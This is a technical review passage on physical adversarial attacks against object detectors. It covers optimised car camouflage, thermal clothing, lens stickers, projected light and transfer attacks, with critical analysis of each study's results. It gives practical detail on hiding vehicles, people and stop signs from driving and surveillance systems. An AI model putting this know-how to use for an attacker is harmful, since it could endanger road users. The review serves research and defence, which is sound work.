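T* = argmin over T of E[ L( f( m ⊙ R(T, c) + (1 − m) ⊙ b ) ) ]

R draws the object with texture T under conditions c, such as camera angle, distance and lighting. The mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, b is the background, and f is the detector. In *R-PGA* by Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), the loss L is the confidence of the correct class in the box that best overlaps the car. E averages over the conditions, as in EOT, but a renderer replaces the distortions to a flat picture. The renderer matters because edits to a finished picture don't fully capture how light interacts with a three-dimensional shape, as *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* explains.

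The average covers many views. Lou and colleagues ran 20,000 steps for one texture with eight views each, or 160,000 rendered images, whereas AFOG takes ten steps on a single image.

### Distant views and conflicting views

A car 15 metres away covers about a ninth as many pixels as one 5 metres away. The texture that Liu and colleagues optimise has 512 by 512 texels, or about 262,000. If a distant car fills 5,000 pixels and each pixel's colour comes from four texels, at most 20,000 texels, or 8%, receive a gradient. A gradient step then changes only scattered points on the texture and leaves the texels between them unchanged.

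Liang and colleagues fill the gaps by copying each gradient to the nearest texels that received none, up to a maximum distance. If that distance is too large, gradients are copied onto unrelated parts of the car and the attack weakens. In simulation, filling the gaps lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) on the car from 11.75 to 3.45, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Copying also gives neighbouring texels the same update, which makes the pattern coarser. This probably accounts for part of the benefit, since coarse patterns survive changes of distance better. Consistent with this, removing the roughness penalty from Liu and colleagues' method lowered its success rate in simulation from 76.8% to 63.7%. *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (2025) describes GRAC, a method that tackles uneven sampling by smoothing the texture directly.

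Gradients from different views can also conflict. A texel on the bonnet may need to be darker to hide the car in the front view and lighter to hide it in the view from above, and averaging the two gradients can leave it almost unchanged. At each step, Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss and keep the hardest view's gradient intact. They subtract from each later gradient any component that lies along the earlier ones, then average the results.

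Suppose only two texels matter, the hardest view has the gradient (1, 0), and an easier view has (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average is (0.2, 0.4), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. Removing the second gradient's component along the first turns it into (0, 0.8), so the average becomes (0.5, 0.4). A small step against this average lowers the hard view's loss two and a half times as fast but hardly lowers the easier view's. In a case like this, the method resolves the conflict in favour of the harder view, although Liang and colleagues say it eliminates conflicting updates. Used alone, the method lowered AP from 11.75 to 8.63, a much smaller drop than the remedy for sparse gradients produced. The two together lowered AP to 2.16.

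The far side of the car receives no gradient from the detector, but a roughness penalty acts on the whole texture and gradually smooths away the pattern there. Liu and colleagues therefore freeze the hidden texels in each step. Without freezing, their success rate fell from 76.8% to 66.6%. They also combine gradients from several target detectors, and these can conflict just as gradients from different views do.

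Lou and colleagues sample hard views more often. Their program keeps a running difficulty score s for every combination of angle, distance and light, and picks combinations with a probability proportional to exp(s). They argue that this limits the worst loss as well as the average one. If each score settles to a confidence between 0 and 1, though, the emphasis is mild, because the hardest combination is picked at most e (about 2.7) times as often as the easiest. PGA, an earlier method from the same group (*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025), makes the task harder by changing the background. It first adds a perturbation to each image's background that helps the detector find the car, then optimises the camouflage against that background.

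### Light, material and Gaussian splatting

Better optimisation can't correct an unrealistic scene. Most of these studies take their images from CARLA, a driving simulator. When Lou and colleagues tested FCA, an older camouflage, in CARLA, it lowered YOLOv3's AP only from 52.5 to 49.8. They blame the weakness of earlier methods partly on crude scenes, missing or idealised lighting, and ignoring how materials reflect light.

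Their alternative starts from photographs of the object. 3D Gaussian splatting represents an object as a large set of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, each with a centre μ, a size and orientation (contained in a matrix Σ), an opacity and a colour. The strength of an ellipsoid at a point x is

g(x) = exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Gaussian falloff is 1 at an ellipsoid's centre, 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. To draw a view, the program projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a blurred spot and blends the spots from front to back. If the nearest spot has an opacity of 0.6 at some pixel and the next has 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour, the second supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20%. Gradient descent adjusts the ellipsoids until the drawn views match the photographs. An attacker can then backpropagate a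 detector's loss through the same rendering steps to the ellipsoids' colours.

In the standard version, an ellipsoid's colour depends on the direction of view, which lets it reproduce highlights and shading. This also lets the optimiser give the same spot a different colour for each camera position. The result is close to a separate attack for each image, and ordinary paint can't reproduce it. PGA had to deal with this problem and with ellipsoids that lie slightly off the surface and cover one another differently as the camera moves.

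R-PGA uses a relightable scene model. It stores the surface's own colour, called albedo, separately from its roughness, metallic quality and orientation, and calculates the reflected light from these properties and a map of the incoming light. The attack changes only the albedo, which is the same from every viewing direction. On a matte surface, brightness is roughly albedo times light. Two areas with albedos of 0.2 and 0.6 differ in brightness by 0.4 in full light and by 0.2 in half light, so the optimised pattern has to work at both contrasts.

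The reconstruction covers only the object. A second network redraws the background to match each change of light. Lou and colleagues trained that network on CARLA images, so part of the scene still depends on the simulator. Removing the relightable model raised YOLOv3's AP from 2.3 to 8.2. They ran this comparison in simulation, so it doesn't show how much relighting helps the attack on a real object.

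### Simulated and real results

The table sets each simulated result beside the physical one. A lower AP or a higher success rate means a stronger attack.

| Camouflage | Detector | Simulated test | Simulated result | Physical test | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, own test | YOLOv3 | About 1,440 views at 10 m | AP 90.2 → 2.2 | 1:24 model car | Shown only as a chart |
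| The same, tested by Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 4,320 images | AP 52.5 → 12.1 | 1:24 model car, about 1,200 images | AP 91.3 → 56.2 |
| R-PGA | YOLOv3 | 4,320 images | AP 52.5 → 2.3 | 1:24 model car, about 1,200 images | AP 91.3 → 28.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Four detectors attacked jointly | 1,728 viewpoints, four kinds of light | 76.8% success | 1:18 model car | 65.7% success |
| Zhu and colleagues, thermal | YOLOv9 | All angles, 2.5–5 m | 86.4% success | Life-size clothing, about 2,000 images | 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors |

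R-PGA lost much of its effect between simulation and the model car. YOLOv3 kept 4% of its starting AP in simulation and 31% on the model car. The드drop in points was larger on the model car, 63 compared with 50, because the starting score was higher there. The simulated images include fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, and YOLOv3 often misses even an unaltered car in them.

Results also vary between test sets from the same simulator. The camouflage by Liang and colleagues left YOLOv3 with 2% of its clean AP in their own CARLA test but 23% in Lou and colleagues' test. The two tests used different angles, distances and weather, and they may have applied the texture differently. A simulated score depends heavily on which views the testers choose.

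The ranking in simulation also did not hold on the physical model car. Lou and colleagues tested six camouflages in both settings, and the one from *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, 2023) came fifth in simulation but second on the model car. It left about 37% of the clean AP in simulation and 36% on the model car, so by this measure it lost no effectiveness. Lou and colleagues report a 6.1-point lead over a different method, which they name as their closest physical rival, but in their own results ACTIVE is closer, at 4.4 points behind. They used one model car and one set of stickers per design, so differences in printing could explain a lead of that size.

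Lighting explains a good deal of the loss. With the camouflage by Liang and colleagues on the model car, YOLOv3's AP was 23.5 in normal light, 63.5 in strong light and 81.5 in low light. With R-PGA, which varies the light during optimisation, the AP was 18.5, 30.3 and 36.4 in the same conditions. GRAC also models light, but the AP with it was still 81.6 in low light.

Liang and colleagues found that the attack was weakest when the camera was low, both in simulation and in physical tests. AP rose slightly with distance in simulation, from 1.2 at 5 metres to 3.9 at 15, but fell with distance on the model car. They suggest that the detector itself gets worse at long range and that uncovered parts, such as the tyres, become harder to see.

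Liu and colleagues lost about 10 percentage points and attribute most of this to differences between the CARLA scenes and the places they photographed. They plan to reproduce the real scenes more accurately, which would test that explanation. Errors in printed colour or in the fit of the film on the model could also have contributed.

A model car is also a simulation. At a scale of 1:24, the camera distances of 20 to 50 centimetres that Lou and colleagues used correspond to 4.8 to 12 metres from a full-size car. The viewing geometry is the same, but a printer's smallest dot is 24 times as large relative to the car, and the air between car and camera adds almost no haze. Neither Liang's nor Lou's results tables include a random pattern as a control.

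### The same approach with a thermal camera

Zhu and colleagues provide that control on life-size clothing, using a thermal camera instead. The camera records heat, not colour, so printed colours are of no use. They built three-dimensional models of a person and a coat, covered them with textures made from real thermal photographs, and made separate versions of the coat for day and night, indoors and outdoors. The pattern consists of a few dozen squares that look dark to the camera because they block body heat. A differentiable renderer passes the detector's gradient to the squares' positions and angles, which are about a hundred numbers, compared with several hundred thousand colour values in a car's texture.

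Eight volunteers wore the finished clothing and turned on the spot while a thermal camera filmed them from 3, 5 or 7 metres. The table shows the share of people YOLOv9 missed.

| Clothing | Simulated | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares placed at random | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised squares | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The optimised clothing lost 6 to 10 percentage points outside the simulation, while the random clothing lost 12 to 15. The difference between them was 48 points in simulation and 54 both indoors and outdoors. By this measure, none of the design's own effect was lost, although the comparison seems to rest on a single random layout. The design may have carried over well because it uses large squares in one dark tone, with no fine detail or printed colours to reproduce, and because the optimisation had already allowed for small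 shifts in the squares' position.

The physical tests also went beyond the simulated conditions. The simulation placed the camera 2.5 to 5 metres away, but in a separate test with people facing the camera, success stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. Success was 81.1% when volunteers stood with their arms hanging down, like the simulated person, but fell to 60.8% when they crossed their arms and covered part of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues also warn that above about 30 degrees Celsius the squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

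An earlier paper, *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, 2024), reports a 91.49% success rate for a thermal attack against Faster R-CNN on two real cars, filmed from various angles and distances. The approach can therefore also work in infrared and on full-size vehicles. In both thermal studies, as in the studies with cars, the attacker fixes one pattern in advance for all views.

### Whether the simulated range contains the real one

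A simulator is good at locating weaknesses because it can cover views that would take weeks to photograph and change one condition while keeping everything else the same. Lou and colleagues mapped how three earlier camouflages performed at every combination of angles and found that all three failed in similar regions, which suggests that the car's shape and uncovered parts are the cause. Liang and colleagues measured an AP of 12.5 with the camera level with the car and 0 at 15 degrees or higher. They attribute the difference to the tyres, which are visible from low down and carry no camouflage. Researchers can use such findings to choose angles for physical tests.

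Simulation alone can't establish that the simulated range of conditions includes the real ones. If it did include them, an attack that worked throughout the range would also work in the physical world. But simulated tests can't reveal the effects of conditions the designers left out, such as crossed arms or an unusual lamp. Adding more random variation widens the range only along the dimensions the designers thought to include. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes a more reliable procedure, in which researchers calibrate the simulator with physical measurements and then check whether its results hold in reality.

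Simulation can also make a system look safer than it is. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares simulated and physical failures of a robot that steers by camera. About a third (28) of the image changes that made the real robot leave its course had seemed harmless in simulation. The robot's task differs from object detection, but a certifier who relies on simulated attacks faces the same problem, because a camouflage that fails in the simulator may still work on the road.

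## Camera experiments: image processing, lens stickers and changing light

In most simulated tests, the rendered picture goes straight to the detector. In a real system, light passes through a lens to a sensor, and an image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's raw readings into the picture the detector receives. Each of these stages changes an attacker's pattern. They also give the attacker other ways to interfere, since a sticker on the lens or a beam of light can alter the picture without anyone touching the object.

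### From light to detector input

Each pixel of a typical sensor measures only one colour, through a mosaic of filters that is half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. The ISP estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. A sensor of 640 by 480 pixels takes 307,200 measurements, from which the ISP produces 921,600 colour values. A per-image attack sets all 921,600 values separately, so the sensor could not produce most of the resulting pictures from any scene. Many cameras have more pixels than the detector's input, which loosens this limit because shrinking the picture combines several measurements into each value.

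White balance then multiplies red, green and blue by separate gains so that a grey object looks grey in yellow or blue light. With a gain of 1.5 on blue, a difference of 0.02 between two blues becomes 0.03. Next, a tone curve brightens the dark areas, commonly by raising each value to the power 1/2.2. This turns a difference of 0.01 in the light into about 0.023 in a dark area (around 0.05) but only 0.005 in a bright one (around 0.8). The camera may then compress the picture, and the detector's software usually shrinks it. Shrinking the width from 1,920 pixels to 640 averages about nine camera pixels into each input pixel.

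The table shows what each stage does to a pattern and whether an attacker's software can pass gradients through a model of it.

| Stage | Effect on a pattern | Gradients through a model |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Blurs fine detail | Yes, if the blur is known |
| Sensor | Adds noise and cuts off very bright areas | Yes, except where it cuts off |
| Demosaicing | Mixes neighbouring colours | Yes for simple averaging, harder for methods that follow edges |
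| Noise removal | Smooths faint, fine variation | Depends on the method |
| White balance | Rescales each colour | Yes, if the gains are known |
| Tone curve | Stretches dark contrast, shrinks bright contrast | Yes |
| Compression | Rounds away fine detail | Only with an approximation of the rounding |
| Resizing | Averages neighbouring pixels | Yes |

Even a mathematically simple image-processing stage causes problems for an attacker who doesn't know its settings. Automatic exposure and white balance also respond to the whole scene, so a bright sky can change how a patch on a jacket looks in the picture.

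### The same patch on six cameras

*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of camera affects a patch attack. The team used two cameras and four phones to photograph one volunteer carrying a printed patch and another in the same scene without one. The detector, a version of YOLOv5, found the person without a patch about equally well on every device, but its results for the person with the patch varied a good deal. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each patch hid its carrier.

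| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thys and colleagues (2019) | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, no camera model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| The same, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
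| The same, worst-case camera settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

Each figure for a single camera is based on 20 photographs, five from each of four sessions, so one photograph changes it by 5 percentage points. The gap between the Canon and the iPhone for the oldest patch is probably real, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

When Wei and colleagues pasted that patch into stored images, it hid 19.7% of people, about the same as its average of 17.5% in the photographs, so cameras don't explain why it did badly overall.

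Conventional ISPs consist of hand-written steps that gradients can't pass through, so the team trained a neural network to imitate one. The network learned from 2,270 pairs of images from before and after processing by an open-source ISP program. It also takes six settings for colour, tone and noise removal as inputs. The optimisation then alternates between 20 steps that change the patch to strengthen the attack under the current camera settings and 20 steps that keep the patch fixed and change the settings to weaken the attack. The patch therefore has to work under the worst settings found so far, whereas EOT optimises for average performance.

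This worst-case search seems to be what helped. Adding the camera model with random settings, which is close to ordinary EOT, barely changed the average success rate (68.3%, compared with 70.0% without the camera model) and left the spread between cameras at 30 points. Wei and colleagues say that the version with random settings outperformed the one without a camera model, but its average success rate was slightly lower.

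They also argue that an ISP naturally weakens attacks, but their tests on stored images suggest otherwise. They ran eight kinds of patch through four simulated ISP settings, and the success rate rose in 31 of the 32 cases. The rate for the patch by Thys and colleagues, for example, rose from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. The rate for random noise rose too, so part of the increase probably came from people becoming slightly harder to detect.

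An ISP may still weaken faint perturbations, which have more fine detail to lose. *RAWild* (2026), a paper on detection from raw sensor data, mentions a 2022 defence that it credits to Zhang and colleagues. The defence passes images through a learned ISP to remove adversarial perturbations, and it works for classification, segmentation and detection.

The physical test was also easier than the digital one. The final patch hid 54.4% of people in the stored images but 95.8% in the photographs. The stored images showed 855 people in many settings, while the photographs showed one person carrying the patch. The camera model processes the patch alone and then pastes it into a finished photograph, so it can't reproduce a white balance that depends on the whole scene. It also leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity.

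Retraining the detector on attacked images stopped the attack almost completely. The final patch then hid nobody in the photographs, and the detector's average precision on clean images fell only from 85.0 to 84.6. This test used existing photographs, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work against a new patch designed to fool it. JPEG compression didn't help. It left the final patch's success rate at 93.3% and raised that of the version without a camera model from 70.0% to 90.8%, an increase that Wei and colleagues do not explain.

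*ISPCloak* (2026) lists a projector attack that also includes a differentiable ISP, as well as attacks that instead exploit one camera's processing so that a pattern works on that particular hardware. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes a simpler remedy, a loss term that restricts the patch's colours to help it withstand varied imaging conditions. When Bagley and colleagues filmed real people, however, even the better patches remained sensitive to lighting, pose and position.

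### Patterns on the lens

A pattern on the lens can affect the whole frame and stays in the same place on the pixel grid, which removes two of the obstacles that a printed patch faces. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, used YOLOv5's gradients to design a lens sticker that hides stop signs but leaves other objects detectable. They modelled its effect on each colour value as

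new value = (1 − α) · original value + α · γ

where α is the sticker's opacity at that point and γ is its colour. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, a bright value of 0.8 falls to 0.56, while a dark value of 0.2 doesn't change at all. The sticker is fixed, but the change it makes depends on what lies behind it.

Zolfi and colleagues consider it impossible to place a pattern on a lens with pixel-level accuracy, so their sticker consists of a few soft-edged coloured ovals. Such a coarse pattern needs larger colour changes to be effective. At a maximum opacity of 0.1, an oval can change a colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 0.031 for digital attacks. Yet in software, ovals this faint lowered the average precision for stop signs only from 95.17 to 93.85. The team therefore used a maximum opacity of 0.4, which lowered the average precision to 52.7.

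The physical test used a webcam with printed stickers on its lens to film a computer screen playing driving videos. The table shows the share of objects detected through the bare lens that the detector missed with a sticker on the lens.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
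| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The optimised design added about 22 percentage points for stop signs and only 2 for other objects, so it made the attack selective. Plain film hid far more stop signs, but it nearly stopped the detector from detecting anything. In most scenes with the optimised sticker, the detector eventually found the stop sign, but late enough to leave a car little time to react.

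Zolfi and colleagues compare the 42.27% with a digital figure of 42.47%, but the physical figure is a share of missed signs and the digital one is a drop in average precision, so their closeness is weak evidence that the attack survived printing. A screen also can't reproduce the depth or the range of brightness of a real street. The team tested plain coloured film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, but not the optimised sticker. The car's display showed a red traffic light as green through cyan film and didn't show a stop sign through red film.

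A follow-up, *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), reduces the sticker to a single patch and finds its properties with a gradient-free search. In all these designs, the attacker uses one fixed pattern for every frame, as with universal overlays on stored images.

Damage to a lens can alter the image in ways that vary with the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies small scratches that have little effect until a bright, compact light shines through them and creates a streak in the image. If the light comes from another car's headlights, the streak follows that car from frame to frame. On stored driving images, simulated streaks made depth-estimation models place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away, and affected detectors that estimate positions in three dimensions. Real scratches on acrylic and glass covers also caused substantial depth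 errors. However, the attacker chooses the scratch once and, as He and colleagues note, cannot adjust it for individual frames.

In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and LiDAR sensors (which measure distance with laser light) with a film that bends light by a fixed angle and has no adversarial pattern. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they tested the attack in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees seriously disrupted lane detection and the vehicle's LiDAR-based estimate of its own motion, and could lead the vehicle into the opposite lane, but it had only a minor effect on the confidence of object detectors.

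A 20-degree shift would make an object 20 metres straight ahead appear about 7 metres to one side, or roughly two lanes away. The detector can still draw a correct box around the object in the picture, so a test of confidence or mAP on the shifted pictures could miss the attack. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that the attacker has to touch the sensors, although they can be reached from outside the car.

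### Screens and projected light

An attacker can use screens or projectors to change a pattern after installing it. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch on several screens that switches between precomputed patterns according to the camera's position. This requires extra hardware, but each pattern then has to work for only part of the range of views, which still includes many possible frames.

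Some vehicles already carry a suitable screen, the digital licence plate. In *CIAplates*, another paper at the same USENIX event, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used commercial digital plates to attack three systems that read plate numbers. The changes covered less than 6.2% of the plate, and some of the attacks succeeded under real-world conditions. These systems read text, so the results don't show whether changing such a small area could hide a whole car from an object detector.

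Projectors have a more basic limit, because they can add light to a surface but can't darken it. A 6,000-lumen projector lighting one square metre adds 6,000 lux. Direct sunlight delivers about 100,000 lux, so the brightest part of the pattern would be only 6% brighter than its surroundings.

Biton and colleagues, whose system optimises a projected patch on the real object, tested it indoors at 100 to 400 lux. They found no significant effect of room lighting and conclude that the attack is robust to it, but 400 lux is only about as bright as an office. They also demonstrated the attack outdoors by projecting patches onto a parked car and a stop sign. In the laboratory, the projected patch removed all of the detector's confidence in white, light grey and yellow cups, but less than half of its confidence in orange and blue ones.

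Distance had the largest effect in these tests. On a 33-centimetre car, the median drop in confidence was 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a projection, so the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

A projected pattern can also depend on the exact viewpoint. With one camera lens, the patches lowered YOLOv3's confidence to 0.16 for the car and 0.15 for a cup. When Biton and colleagues took the higher score from two lenses side by side, confidence was 0.59 for the car and 0.53 for the cup. Taking the higher score can only help the detector, but the size of the difference suggests that a small sideways move can undo much of the attack's effect.

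The optimisation loop is also slow. One of the adapted attacks allows 1,000 updates by default. If each update needs one new frame at 30 frames a second, a full run takes at least 33 seconds, during which the object and the camera have to stay still.

Lasers can follow a moving target more easily. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) describes a system that observes the scene, estimates what the victim's camera sees, and adjusts the laser to match. Li and colleagues add that the system predicts the position and orientation of traffic signs and uses reinforcement learning to choose the laser pattern in real time. Of the attacks on objects in the scene, this comes closest to adapting frame by frame. However, it targets a classifier, and a laser beam has far too few adjustable properties to make a separate faint change at every pixel. In *Blinded by the Beam* (2026), Solanki, Amiri and colleagues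 say that earlier laser attacks were difficult to use in real time because they required constant adjustment.

An attacker can also shine light directly into the camera. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes patterns projected from a distance that exploit lens flare and automatic exposure to create false objects or alter real ones. The attacker doesn't need to touch the camera or the object, but has little control over the pattern's fine detail because it has to pass through reflections inside the lens.

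The most flexible device is a transparent display in front of the lens. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) proposes one based on augmented-reality glasses technology. All the light that reaches the camera passes through the display, which can add a pattern suited to the object in view. In principle, the pattern could cover the whole image and change from one frame to the next.

It would still respond at least one frame late. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres between frames. In that time, a sign 20 metres ahead and 300 pixels from the centre of the picture would shift outwards by about 7 pixels. An attacker could predict most of this movement, and a coarse pattern would tolerate the remaining error. A perturbation with pixel-level detail would need almost perfect prediction and a display in sharp focus for the camera.

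### Changes made after the sensor

Malicious software inside the camera or the car, such as altered ISP code, avoids these optical limits because it edits the picture after capture, as the HitM attack on camera data does. The attack is therefore digital, even if the camera is filming a real street. A display in front of the sensor is a physical attack because it changes the light that the sensor receives.

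*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studies this kind of attack on self-driving cars, using hidden malicious programs (Trojans) that alter the output of cameras and LiDAR sensors. It assumes that the attacker has only partial information and must respect the data formats that protect the sensors' integrity. An attacker who controls the video stream therefore doesn't necessarily have access to the detector's gradients, but may not need them, since they could replay old frames or paint an object out of the picture. A faint perturbation would mainly help the attacker avoid notice by people or software checking the video.

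## Experiments without the target's gradients: transfer and queries

Few attackers outside a laboratory can compute the gradients of the detector they want to fool. A company that sells a camera or a car normally keeps the detector's weights inside the device or on its own servers. Even if the company started from a public model such as YOLO26, further training on its own images would have changed the weights. Attackers without the target's gradients can use transfer or query attacks instead. In a transfer attack, they compute the pattern on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on the target making similar mistakes. In a query attack, they send altered images to the target and use its outputs to improve the pattern. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides query attacks into score-based ones, in which the attacker receives confidence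 scores, and decision-based ones, in which the attacker receives only the predicted label.

### Faint perturbations lose most of their effect in transfer

Yahn and colleagues report results for DAG, the 2017 attack that mislabels every region proposal, as a transfer attack. Computed on a surrogate, DAG lowered DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 28.6 mAP, a drop of about a third, and a Swin detector from 56.8 to 50.7, a drop of about a tenth. AFOG, computed on the target itself, lowered both scores by roughly nine tenths.

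However, the table combines results from several papers. Yahn and colleagues took DAG's figures from a 2024 paper that allowed a budget of 0.063 and 50 steps, while AFOG had 0.031 and ten steps. The larger budget should have helped DAG, so it can't explain why DAG did worse. The clean scores are a bigger problem, because Yahn and colleagues measured them on their own versions of the detectors. Another attack in the table, UEA, also left Swin at exactly 50.7. Perhaps neither attack did much to Swin and its clean score in the 2024 tests was close to 50.7, in which case DAG lowered the score by even less than a tenth.

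The same contrast appears on the older benchmark PASCAL VOC. DAG can attack Faster R-CNN directly and reduced it to 3.56 mAP. It can attack SSD300 only by transfer, and reduced it only from 76.11 to 64.0 mAP. UEA reduced SSD300 to 20.0 mAP, but its largest pixel change on Faster R-CNN was 0.343, eleven times AFOG's budget.

In a more even comparison, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used an attack called EBAD, with a budget of 10/255, to compute perturbations on each of seven detectors, then tested each set on all seven using 500 COCO images. The perturbations lowered mAP by an average of 21.7% on the detector used to compute them and 7.1% on the others. In a separate test on 5,000 images, random noise of the same strength lowered the mAP of these seven detectors by about 4.3%, so noise alone may account for more than half of the transferred effect.

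Nguyen and colleagues found that a detector's weakness to white-box attacks doesn't predict its weakness to transferred ones. A YOLOv3 with a small backbone lost 43.4% of its mAP to perturbations computed on it, the most of any detector, but only 4.4% on average to perturbations computed on the others, the least of any. They also describe DETR as relatively robust, because it lost only 8.0% in the white-box test. That figure probably reflects a weak attack, because AFOG has since removed nine tenths of DETR's score with a smaller budget. In the same evaluation, TOG lowered the mAP of the standard YOLOv3 by 60% and EBAD by only 22%. The gap between a strong white-box attack and a transferred one is therefore probably wider than the averages of 21.7% and 7.1% suggest.

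Attacks transfer better when they use more surrogates. The table shows the percentage of mAP that five detectors lost to EBAD perturbations computed without access to those detectors. The pair of surrogates was Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four added SSD and FCOS.

| Target | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2% | 19.8% | 27.6% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
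| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Libra R-CNN, which closely resembles one of the surrogates, lost the most of its score. GLIP and Grounding DINO, which also learned from text, lost little. Small objects were easier to hide in every case. When the attack used four surrogates, Grounding DINO lost 14.2% of its score on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels and 3.5% on large ones.

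### Visible patches transfer better

A patch can contain large, high-contrast shapes, which different detectors are more likely to respond to in the same way. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes patches against pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure. A patch designed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, but patches from YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches designed on D-DETR, a transformer, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, compared with 16 to 62% for patches transferred from YOLO models to D-DETR. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which studies patches with a separate trigger, also reports less success across detector families. In one scenario, attacks designed on YOLOv3 succeeded 50.0% of the time on YOLOv5 and 26.1% on EfficientDet.

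*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents TriPatch, which is designed to improve transfer by attacking three stages of detection together. One loss lowers the confidence of every "person" box, and another reduces the overlap between confident boxes and the real person. The stated aim of the third is to make confident boxes suppress one another during non-maximum suppression. But its formula multiplies the confidences of two boxes by a penalty that grows with their overlap. Minimising this loss pushes the boxes apart, which helps them survive suppression. If the loss helps the attack, it probably does so by lowering the confidences.

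The table gives some of the results on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. As in the test by Thys and colleagues, the score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Target | mAP, patch trained on the target | Average mAP, patches trained on seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 35.5 |

These averages depend on whether the targets are in the rows of the paper's table, as its heading says, or in the columns, as the text says. The text is more plausible because it makes Faster R-CNN the hardest target, as it is for most of the older patches in the paper's comparison. On that reading, an attacker without access to the target does at most 13 points out of 100 worse in these four cases. There is no random patch as a control, so part of the drop may come from covering the body.

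The comparison with older patches provides little evidence about transfer, because TriPatch's scores in it come from patches trained on the target. The physical test used a printed patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and angles of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. The test isn't evidence of transfer, because its description identifies neither the detector used to make the patch nor the one attacked. The distances are also very short for pedestrian detection, since a car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second.

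### Optimising against several detectors at once

Liu and colleagues optimized their car camouflage jointly against four detectors: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. They chose these by computing each candidate detector's gradient on the same images and comparing the gradients' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. They started with the least similar pair and kept adding the detector least similar to those already chosen. The closely related Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN worked much worse as a pair than more varied detectors did, and adding a fifth surrogate to the four helped very little.

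Similarity between a surrogate and the target, by contrast, improves transfer. A camouflage designed on Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than one designed on YOLOv3 alone, although YOLOv3 is convolutional. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Swin-T's gradients, which are closer than YOLOv3's to those of the convolutional detectors they tested. An attacker therefore wants surrogates that differ from one another but resemble the target, and can't measure that resemblance when the target is closed.

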